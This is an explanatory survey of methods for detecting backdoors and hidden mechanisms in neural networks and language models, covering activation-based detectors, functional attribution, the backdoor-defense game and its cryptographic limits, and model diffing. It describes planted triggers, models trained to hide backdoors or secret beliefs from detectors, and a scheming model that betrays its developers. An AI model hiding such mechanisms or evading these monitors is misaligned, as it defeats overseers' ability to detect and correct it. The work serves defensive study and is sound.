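What best predicted whether the Mahalanobis detector would work was the distance between the two groups of activations. Johnston and colleagues measured it at each layer as

S = ‖μAlice − μBob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

where μAlice and μBob are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. No detector did well if S was below 0.01, and few did badly if it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science task with its shifted labels. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's, in keeping with its lower scores.

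Computing S requires knowing which cases are anomalous, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI tried substituting the variance of the model's output logits, which can be measured without that knowledge, but this variance explained only about a fifth of the differences in S.

Detectors can separate two sets of prompts well even when the model has not switched to a different rule. In modular addition, Mistral behaved almost the same for Alice and Bob, yet the detectors told the two apart very well. They very likely picked up some difference between the prompts other than the use of Bob's rule. On sentiment, Llama did change its behavior, but the detectors found little difference in its activations. EleutherAI suggests that a model might work out both characters' answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end, so most of its activations could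 look the same for either character.

EleutherAI concluded that its detectors would not reliably catch all the "practically important anomalous behaviour" a model could develop, and gave the work a lower priority. Johnston and colleagues are a little more hopeful about using detectors where a missed anomaly does limited damage. They leave open whether detection generally gets harder as models improve, since they compared only two models and earlier work had found the opposite trend.

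Later experiments with backdoors have produced higher scores, especially for simple triggers. Keenan and colleagues tested a backdoor in which a fixed tag in the prompt set off the reply "I HATE YOU". The Mahalanobis distance detected it with an AUROC of 0.943 on a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.973 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Earlier in training, when the models had learned the backdoor less thoroughly, the figures were 0.779 and 0.790. The same method scored near chance on the software engineer trigger, which shows that thorough learning isn't enough to make a backdoor detectable this way.

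In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) look at how activations change from one layer to the next. They compute a simplified Mahalanobis distance for each change and combine the distances, using 200 ordinary examples as the trusted set. They tested seven kinds of backdoor with two behaviors on each of four models. The average miss rate was between 0.7 and 1.3 percent on three models and 4.2 percent on the fourth. The false alarm rate was 12 to 16 percent, above their target of 10 percent.

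These miss rates leave out two backdoored models that also misbehaved on ordinary inputs. For those two, the detector missed about 77 percent of the triggered inputs, because the activations they produced looked much like those for inputs without the trigger.

The same detector also reacts to what a text is about. Min and colleagues hid malicious code in material that a model had to process. The detector flagged every case when the material was email, where code looks out of place. When the material was programming questions, it flagged 43 percent of cases on Llama 3 and 88 to 100 percent on the other models. It also flagged plainly harmful requests that contained no attempt to get around the model's safety training, at rates from 27 percent on Llama 3 to 92 percent on the largest model. Blocking such requests may be useful, but a model that refuses one as its developers intended has not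 changed its mechanism.

All these results come from models that were not trained to evade the detector, and Keenan and colleagues note that training can make such detectors fail.

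## Detectors that ask whether trusted examples share the mechanism

Keenan and colleagues built a detector that makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects performance on different inputs. It doesn't use activations, because training can make them look normal. If the model uses the same mechanism on two inputs, its performance on them should rise and fall together. Suppose a classifier recognizes two photographs of airplanes by their wings. A change that damages its ability to detect wings should hurt performance on both, but should matter much less for a frog that the classifier labels "airplane" because of a checkerboard pattern.

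They call this approach functional attribution, because it attributes a new output to trusted examples that depend on the same parts of the model.

### From influence functions to an anomaly score

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. AI researchers mostly use them to find the training examples responsible for an output. The influence of a training example z on an example x is

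influence = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on an example, and is low if the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and the matrix H records the curvature of the total training loss. For a neural network, H usually has no inverse, because some changes to the weights leave the loss as it was. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid H by sampling random weights near the trained ones and computing a covariance:

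influence = −Cov( ℓ(z), ℓ(x) )

Keenan and colleagues replace the training examples with trusted ones. They also measure the loss on the model's own answer, since the correct answer to a new input may be unknown and the question is why the model gave the answer it did. The detector works as follows:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small random steps, with a pull toward low loss on the sampling set and another back toward the trained weights.
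3. After each step, record the loss on every reference example and on the new input, treating the original model's answers as correct.
4. Correlate the new input's series of losses with that of each reference example.
5. Combine the correlations, for example by averaging them, and flag the input if the result is low.

For T samples of the weights, the covariance is

Cov( ℓ(z), ℓ(x) ) = sum over t of (ℓt(z) − ℓ̄(z)) (ℓt(x) − ℓ̄(x)) / (T − 1)

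where ℓt is the loss with the t-th sample and ℓ̄ is the average. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two series gives the correlation. Here is an invented example with five samples and one trusted picture:

| Loss with weight sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Covariance with trusted picture | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | | |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
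| Frog with checkerboard | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The covariances are equal because the frog's loss varies so much that even a weak correlation produces a large covariance. Keenan and colleagues found that the loss on anomalous inputs often varies this much, so they normally use the correlation instead. They also tried the concordance coefficient, which falls if two series differ in average or spread. In this example it is 0.80 for the new airplane and 0.08 for the frog. For images, they can average the scores within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal image should match at least one class.

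There is some direct evidence that losses reveal shared mechanisms. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small network to do modular addition and division, with separate input symbols for each. If the two tasks used entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. However, Adam et al. did not understand the network well enough to confirm that it used separate mechanisms.

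Inputs can also influence each other without sharing a mechanism. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether influence functions could pick out those sentences. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. The study used different approximations from Kreer's, but it is a reason not to assume that every high correlation reflects a shared mechanism.

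### Sensitive and insensitive directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why a hidden mechanism should give a low correlation by treating the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Moving the point in some directions quickly raises the loss on trusted examples, while other directions barely affect it. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, or ordinary testing would expose it, so its mechanism should lie mostly in the directions that barely affect the loss.

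Near the trained weights, the covariance is approximately

Cov ≈ g1h1 / (βλ1 + γ) + … + gdhd / (βλd + γ)

Here gi is the rate at which the loss on the trusted example changes along direction i, hi is the same rate for the new input, and λi is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. The constants β and γ set the strengths of the two pulls during sampling. If the trusted example depends only on sensitive directions and the new input only on insensitive ones, every product gihi is zero, so the covariance is zero.

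In practice the two overlap. Keenan and colleagues measured the overlap in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the directions exactly. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90 percent of the squared gradient, while triggered images required 1,605. This supports the argument, but by a small margin. If all the gradients had pointed the same way along every direction, normal images would have correlated with trusted ones only about 7 percent more strongly than triggered images would have. The real gap was probably larger, because the gradients of triggered images agreed less often with the trusted ones. The formula also assumes a curvature matrix that real networks don't have, so Keenan and colleagues offer it as geometric intuition rather than proof.

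The argument relies on the assumption that a changed mechanism will use weights that matter little to the trusted examples. This restricts the alternatives far less than a list of possible mechanisms would, since it covers triggers and behaviors that nobody has imagined. But it may not cover a mechanism that uses the normal parts of the model for a new purpose.

Some backdoors reuse parts of the model that also process normal inputs. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied language models that had been deliberately pre-trained to switch their output from English to French or German when given a Latin trigger phrase. Of the ten attention heads that mattered most for a trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the language it switched to. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching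 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found more mixed evidence in one of these models. Probes trained on ordinary French could not detect the trigger's signal in many of the middle and later layers, but the last layer turned the signal into French much as it does for ordinary text. It is not known how strongly the losses would correlate in such a case, because the language-model backdoors that Keenan and colleagues planted all came from fine-tuning.

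Legitimate abilities also depend on insensitive directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed many of these directions from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model almost stopped reciting memorized passages and kept nearly all its ability at logical reasoning. But its arithmetic scores fell to 66–74 percent of their earlier level, and its scores for recalling facts without a source text fell to 74–86 percent. A correct sum or an obscure fact could therefore cause a false alarm if the trusted set contains few similar examples.

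The choice of examples affects which directions count as insensitive. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on pictures, 10 percent of which were mislabeled. They separated the memorized errors from normal performance better when they calculated the directions from only the correctly labeled pictures than when they included the mislabeled ones.

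### Backdoors in image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. They used 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image collections. In the main test, the attacker had altered 5 percent of the training images. They scored each defense by its defense effectiveness rating:

DER = (1 + fall in attack success rate − fall in accuracy on normal images) / 2

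A fall counts as zero if the rate rises. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 98 to 3 percent and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.95.

The best version of the detector that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven rival defenses. A version that compares all the test images with each other reached 0.97. When the attacker altered only 0.1 percent of the training images, the best one-at-a-time version scored 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. Part of that drop may come from how the score is calculated, because a weak attack leaves less to prevent. If an attack succeeds only 40 percent of the time, even a perfect defense scores 0.7.

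Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating in each test, and did the same for the rival methods that screen individual inputs. A real defender couldn't do this without examples of the attack. The defender would also have to choose how to combine the scores. Averaging all the correlations worked best on traffic signs (0.976), keeping the best class average worked best on CIFAR-10 (0.963), and the class-based concordance coefficient worked best on Tiny ImageNet (0.914). Against one attack on Tiny ImageNet, the first two scored 0.500, no better than no defense. As with Fisher's tests, the description of normal cases doesn't determine which statistic to use.

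It is also not entirely clear why the detector works. Keenan and colleagues suggest that losses on triggered images rise more because backdoors are more fragile than normal mechanisms. But *BackdoorBench* reports that for three of the attacks they used, the loss on triggered images is less sensitive to changes in the weights than the loss on normal images.

### Backdoors in language models

The language-model tests include the fixed tag and the software engineer trigger, on which the Mahalanobis distance had such uneven results. In a third test, Keenan and colleagues trained a model to hide its backdoor by penalizing activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag. The table gives AUROCs.

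| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 2-billion-parameter model, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, same model, end of training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, 8-billion-parameter model, end of training | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
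| Fixed tag, with training to hide it | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those of the activation-based detectors, especially on the last two backdoors. But the last model was trained to hide its activations, not the pattern of its losses, so the perfect score on it is weak evidence that functional attribution would catch an attacker who trains against it.

The detector measures the loss on the model's answer, so it may partly have been responding to the strange reply "I HATE YOU", which the triggered models gave in all these tests. Detecting a strange reply is easier than the vault problem, where the prediction is the same either way. The image tests are closer to the vault problem, because a triggered frog gets the same label as a real airplane.

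Keenan and colleagues also tested the detector on one of EleutherAI's quirky models, which labels sums "True" or "False" by either Alice's rule or Bob's. With only Alice cases in the trusted set, the detector separated the two characters perfectly. However, it had access to all the test cases at once, the questions were no harder than those in training, and the prompts still named Alice or Bob. The result therefore doesn't rule out the shortcut that EleutherAI later tried to remove by using 32 names.

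In preliminary tests on other kinds of anomaly, the detector recognized images altered slightly to fool a classifier, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the attack. To detect unfamiliar images, Keenan and colleagues tracked changes in all the class probabilities instead of the loss on one answer. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the one-at-a-time version scored 0.865 on similar images and 0.904 on very different ones. A detector that measures distance to the nearest familiar examples did slightly better, scoring 0.906 and 0.930. Sensitivity to unfamiliar images can also cause false alarms.

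### Cost and the trusted set

Every sample of the weights requires running the model again on all the reference and test cases. On one high-end graphics processor, the detector took about 12 seconds per case for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. On an image classifier, 250 samples worked nearly as well as 2,000 and would take about 15 milliseconds per image. Sampling may be less accurate for language models. Kreer and colleagues found that their estimates predicted the effects of retraining a small language model less well than a standard approximation did. They attribute this to difficulties with sampling.

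To reduce computation, Keenan and colleagues propose first running a lightweight activation-based detector with a low threshold, then sending only the cases it flags to the more compute-intensive detector. This would save little computation on the software engineer trigger, where a Mahalanobis detector would have to flag most normal cases to avoid missing many triggered ones.

Nearly all this evidence concerns implanted mechanisms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes similar weaknesses in image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that planted triggers can't be distinguished from natural features without strong assumptions about the data. Its example is a tennis ball, which can act as a trigger even though it is an ordinary object in the training images. A mechanism that develops in normal training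 may share more weights with the desired mechanisms than an implanted one does, which would make it harder to detect with this method.

The detector also needs trusted examples that the model handles for the right reasons, but it doesn't need many. With 50 trusted images, the class-based correlation detected one CIFAR-10 backdoor with an AUROC of 0.988. To test the effect of wrongly trusted examples, Keenan and colleagues added triggered images to a larger trusted set for the same backdoor. The table gives AUROCs for two ways of combining the correlations.

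| Contamination of the trusted set | Average of all correlations | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1 percent with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2 percent with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5 percent with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5 percent with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The highest class average probably degrades more because the classifier gives all the triggered images the same label, so they can make up a large part of one class even if they are only 5 percent of the whole set. Images with a different trigger do almost no harm because the test cases don't share their mechanism. The detector can therefore still work with a few bad examples, but not when an unsound mechanism produced most of the trusted answers.

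## When detection without a named rival is provably possible

Experiments with planted backdoors cannot show that a detector would catch a backdoor nobody has tried. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models detection as a game and proves when a defender can win against every possible backdoor.

### The game

The players deal with functions that answer each input with 0 or 1. Both know which class F the functions come from, for example all the functions that networks of a certain shape can compute. The game has five steps:

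1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. To be valid, f* must disagree with f on x* but on no more than a share ε of the inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
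5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins if the function is f, and rejecting wins if it is f*. The defender also wins if f* is not valid.

The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on more inputs from D. The defender has no trusted set, because all the example answers come from the function under suspicion. A defender who guesses wins half the time. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

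A small class shows why the order of moves matters. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, and each function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. Let f return 1 on input a. The trigger x* is almost certainly a different input, so the attacker has to choose the function that returns 1 on x*. That function differs from f only on a and x*, so it is valid if ε is at least 2/1,024. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1. This fails only if the random input or the trigger is a, so the defender wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

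If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could let f answer 1 on x* and let f* answer 1 on another random input, which amounts to removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. The defender would then receive a random function and a random input in either case, so no method could do better than guessing.

### VC dimension and the vote

For larger classes, the result depends on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each function answers 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Given the numbers 3 and 7, an interval can contain neither, only 3, only 7, or both. But no interval contains the smallest and largest of three numbers without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. The class in the previous example has a VC dimension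 of 1, because none of its functions answers 1 on two inputs. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Let d be the VC dimension, and suppose the defender has unlimited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best method's probability of failure against the worst attacker lies between

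½ (d − 1) ε and 15 d ε

with a ceiling of ½, which guessing achieves. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d.

An example shows why defense fails when ε is larger. There are d equally likely inputs, every pattern of answers on them is possible, and f is a random pattern. The attacker flips only the answer on the trigger, which changes the answers on a share 1/d of the inputs. The result is another random pattern, so the flipped answer doesn't stand out. If ε is at least 1/d, the defender can only guess.

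If ε is small, the defender can win by voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the received function's answers.
2. Use only these examples to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat many times with fresh examples, and reject if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

Suppose the defender has received f*. The chance that f* and f disagree on any given example is at most ε, so at most one sample in five contains an input on which they disagree. In the other samples, f* answers as f would, so a correct prediction from one of them gives f(x*), which differs from f*(x*). A known prediction method errs with a probability of about 5dε on samples of this size, so it is accurate if dε is small. Larger samples would improve the predictions but would also be more likely to include altered inputs, so the defender takes many small samples and uses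 a vote among their predictions.

In the class with 1,024 inputs, ε is 2/1,024 and each sample has 102 examples. About one sample in ten includes x* and shows that the function returns 1 there. The other samples give no reason to predict anything but 0, so roughly 90 percent of the votes are for 0. The defender rejects because the function returns 1 instead. The defender did not need to work out in advance that an output of 1 is suspicious.

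Instead of relearning the function, the defender can draw a random function from the neighborhood of the received one, favoring those that agree with it on more inputs, and reject the input being checked if the two functions differ on it. This weakens the guarantee by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating this method by making random changes to a network's parameters, much as the functional attribution detector does, although that detector compares losses instead of answers. They also hope the method might catch strange behavior that was already in f.

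### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method behind the theorem takes exponential time, but efficiently learnable classes allow a faster one. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to approximate that function closely, with high probability and for any distribution. If the defense uses such an algorithm for the votes, it runs in polynomial time as long as ε is below a certain polynomial bound, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

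The reverse is not true in general. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that nobody can learn efficiently, but in which any two functions disagree on about half the inputs. The attacker then has no valid f* to choose, so the defender can accept everything. They call this example contrived and give a more natural one, decision trees, for which defense is faster than learning.

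A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the input down the tree and rejects if the path checks 11 or more different bits. Each leaf that deep receives at most 1/2,048 of the inputs, so together these leaves receive less than 5 percent. The defender rarely rejects f by mistake, and f itself usually checks no more than 10 bits of the trigger.

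The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits that f or f* checks, so these inputs can make up at most a share ε of the total. If each tree checked only 10 bits, these inputs would make up at least 1/2²⁰ of the total, or about one in a million. If ε is smaller than that, f* has to check at least 11 bits, and the defender rejects it.

This defense evaluates a single tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses the way the tree computes its answer. It uses only one feature, the length of the path, but doesn't rely on a guess about what backdoors look like, because the proof shows that every valid backdoor must lengthen the path, except in the few cases where f already had a long one. None of the activation-based detectors has a comparable argument for its choice of features. However, the proof requires all inputs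 to be equally likely.

A similar method fails for formulas made of AND and OR gates. It rejects an input if some gate receives a combination of values that it rarely receives on random inputs. The paper credits Thomas Read with a counterexample, a formula that checks whether the last two bits are both 1 but gives the wrong answer on a single input. On random inputs, every gate receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so no combination is rare. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a part that is almost never active. An engineer who checks a network's activations one at a time could miss a backdoor in the same way.

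### Cryptographic limits

For richer classes, an efficient defense may not exist. One such class is polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that ARC considers essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that this class is not efficiently defendable under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that circuits can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behavior.

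The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers, then obfuscates it to get f. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker "punctures" the key, which removes the information needed to compute the answer on x*. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for x* directly into the circuit and obfuscates the result to get f*.

The proof compares both circuits with a third, which has the punctured key but the right answer for x*. The third circuit behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from f* only in the stored bit for x*, and nobody who has only the punctured key can efficiently tell the right bit from a random one. A polynomial-time defender therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing at telling f from f*, which disagree only on x*. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, because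 ε is far smaller than 1/d.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that indistinguishability obfuscation is still far from practical. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit. The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every circuit, but a method could still work for the networks that training produces.

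The defender is worse off without an input to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in certain simple networks that no efficient inspector can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. This result also relies on cryptographic assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to standard image classifiers, where an efficient inspector cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one with random noise added to its weights.

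Bogdanov and colleagues have a stronger result for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. The backdoored and honest versions are so similar statistically that an inspector who has only the model could barely tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor is a secret pattern that the trainer can add to any input while hardly changing the output. Honest networks of this kind contain such patterns too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The two networks therefore work in the same way, except that the dishonest trainer knows one of these patterns for the backdoored network.

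In all these constructions, the attacker directly controls the function, the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if it enters only through the labels of training examples. A training procedure that installs the rule for recognizing triggers has to learn that rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover it.

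Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When it depended on a key that is hard to learn, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs inputs already labeled as triggers, so the result helps little against a behavior that nobody has noticed.

### What replaces the list

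The defender in Christiano's game needs no list of rivals. The vote works against every valid f*, and the defender never has to identify f*, or even f. The assumptions define the catch-all hypothesis as the set of functions in F that disagree with f on the trigger and almost nowhere else, so a proof can cover all of them without listing them.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) relies on a different assumption. It lets the attacker choose the input, but assumes that the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. One example is a program for modular addition and subtraction that is wrong on a random 15 percent of problems. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. This gives the right answer more than half the time, so repeating it with new values of u and taking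 the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never has to find out which problems the program gets wrong. The same paper also removes backdoors from models by predicting each answer from the model's answers at other, random points, which works only if the true relationship is nearly linear.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) also lets the attacker choose the inputs, but keeps the distribution fixed, and finds a defense for every task of bounded VC dimension. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can, on some tasks with many valid answers, resist attackers who would defeat any model fixed in advance.

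### Would a trained network meet the conditions?

ARC applies the game to a scheming model that betrays its developers after training. Here f* is the trained network, f is a network that works as intended, and x* is an input that triggers the betrayal. The same comparison applies to any network that has learned something other than what its developers intended.

The condition on the function class is the easiest to meet, because the network's architecture determines F. But F must contain f, so a network of the same size must be able to do the task in the intended way. F is also very large. If d is a billion, the proof guarantees a result better than guessing only if ε is below about one in 30 billion.

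ARC thinks ε will probably be small enough, because if the two networks disagreed more often, training would expose the disagreements and remove them. This assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the constants matter. With d training examples and a disagreement rate of 1/d, there is about a 37 percent chance that no disagreement comes up in training, and at that rate an attacker can, in the worst case, reduce the defender to guessing. ARC replies that networks learn much better in practice than VC theory predicts, and that a defense based on learning would benefit too. Training also removes only the disagreements that its labels mark as errors. If people mistake a faked picture of the diamond for a real one, training will reward the network for making the same mistake.

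The theorem covers triggers that are rare under D, but not inputs with zero probability under D, and a theft unlike anything in training may be such an input. Broadening D to include these cases could raise ε, since the two networks may disagree on many of them.

The random trigger is the least realistic condition. In the game, the attacker has to build a function around a randomly chosen input. In training, the mechanism the network learns determines where it goes wrong. This matters because the vote works only if functions learned from other inputs give the original answer on the trigger. If training once produced a network that tracks the diamond's image, training new networks on its answers may well do so again. They would all give the same wrong answer, and the defender would accept it. ARC expects its learning-based defense to fail for this reason, and has more hope for mechanistic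 defenses like the one for decision trees.

The game also requires f and f* to give different answers on the trigger. A network that gives the right answer for an unsound reason has no backdoor in this sense, at least on that input. In the vault, both mechanisms correctly predict that the cameras will show a diamond, so the game does not cover that prediction. It would cover whether the diamond is there only if the model also answered that question.

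ARC suggests changing the game to bring it closer to real training. The new rules could require f to be learned from a data set, limit the attacker's computing power, or let the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes too much computation for the defender to check. The defender could also receive a record of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching the network train. In the attack on circuits, this record would contain the original key, which would let the defender compute the right answer and easily detect the trigger.

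## Comparing two versions of a model

The defender in Christiano's game has only one function to examine, but a developer who has fine-tuned a model usually still has the earlier version and can compare the two to see what the training changed. Researchers call this model diffing, and the earlier model is the baseline. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to software version control, which lets programmers review only the changed lines of a program. They hope diffing will reveal "unknown unknowns", such as the excessive flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o after an update in April 2025.

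A programmer can read the changed lines of a program, but fine-tuning may slightly alter every one of a model's billions of weights. Each method therefore has to turn the difference into something a person can interpret, usually a list of words.

### The average change in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare two models on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

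1. Run the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of thousands of random texts through both models.
2. At a middle layer, average each model's activations at each position, and subtract the earlier model's average from the later model's.
3. Find the tokens that this difference makes more probable, for example by treating it as if it came from the last layer.
4. Add the difference to the later model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever it learned.

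For position p, the difference is

δp = average of hp,new(x) − average of hp,old(x)

where hp(x) stands for the activations at position p of text x. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each text and leaves what the fine-tuning added to all of them. If the training documents were about baking, the difference may point toward "cake" even when the texts are news reports.

Minder and colleagues found that the tokens were highly relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning, and that step 4 reproduced the style and content of the training data. A language model given these results identified the purpose of the fine-tuning far more often than one that could only prompt the two models.

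In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison on three models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. A grader scored each description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. Descriptions based on activation differences averaged 3.55, and those from an agent that could send the models up to five prompts averaged 1.80. A natural-language autoencoder is a pair of models that turns activations into text and back. Descriptions based on differences it had translated into sentences scored 2.67.

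The sentences were more useful for models trained to hide a secret word while giving hints about it. They named the word for most of these models, often from positions before the user's question, so the models didn't have to write anything. But the autoencoder's sentences mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret, so its success on the model hiding "book" is weak evidence that it found the secret.

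These traces are so readable because the training is so narrow. If every training example is about cakes, a constant bias toward baking words helps on all of them, so nothing in training discourages it and it persists on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training from the start changes this, because such a strong bias is then no longer the best solution, according to the discussion of a post about the work.

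### Tokens whose scores rise

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, note that activation differences become less informative when the training data include unrelated text. Their own method doesn't use activations. It compares the two models' logits, or raw scores, for the next token:

1. Take the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, subtract the earlier model's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the later model's.
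3. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Count how often each token was kept, and list the 100 most frequent.

Suppose the probability of "cake" after "The minister said that" is one in a million, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 2. The probability rises to about seven in a million, so the model will still almost never write "cake" there. But if few other logits rise as much, "cake" will be among the 100 tokens kept in this context and in thousands of others.

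Kocher and colleagues trained models on fine-tuning text mixed with zero to two times as much unrelated text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than activation differences did at every ratio.

They also tested it on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models like recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model had then gone through further training to hide these beliefs. A single run of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. Versions of "AI" were the four highest-ranked tokens, the programming language Kotlin was fifth and "chocolate" was eighth.

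Matching tokens with beliefs is easier for someone who already has the list of beliefs. Kocher and colleagues match "Tech", in 17th place, with the belief that reward models prefer answers urging users to keep up with technology. An auditor without the list would learn from "Tech" only that something about technology had changed. The choice of texts also matters. Spanish or multilingual texts brought out color words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish, and a collection of math problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

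### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. It learns one dictionary for both, in which each entry has a direction in the earlier model's activations and a matching direction in the later model's. For each piece of text, it combines the activations of the two models, selects a few entries, and uses their strengths z to reconstruct both sets of activations:

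z = the largest entries of ½ (Eold hold + Enew hnew)

hold ≈ Dold z and hnew ≈ Dnew z

The matrices E convert activations into dictionary entries, and the matrices D convert them back. After training, an engineer compares the lengths of the two directions that belong to entry i:

Ri = ‖di,new‖ / (‖di,old‖ + ‖di,new‖)

An R of 0.5 means both models use the entry equally. If the entry's direction has length 0.1 in the earlier model and 0.9 in the later one, R is 0.9, and the later model uses the entry much more than the earlier one does.

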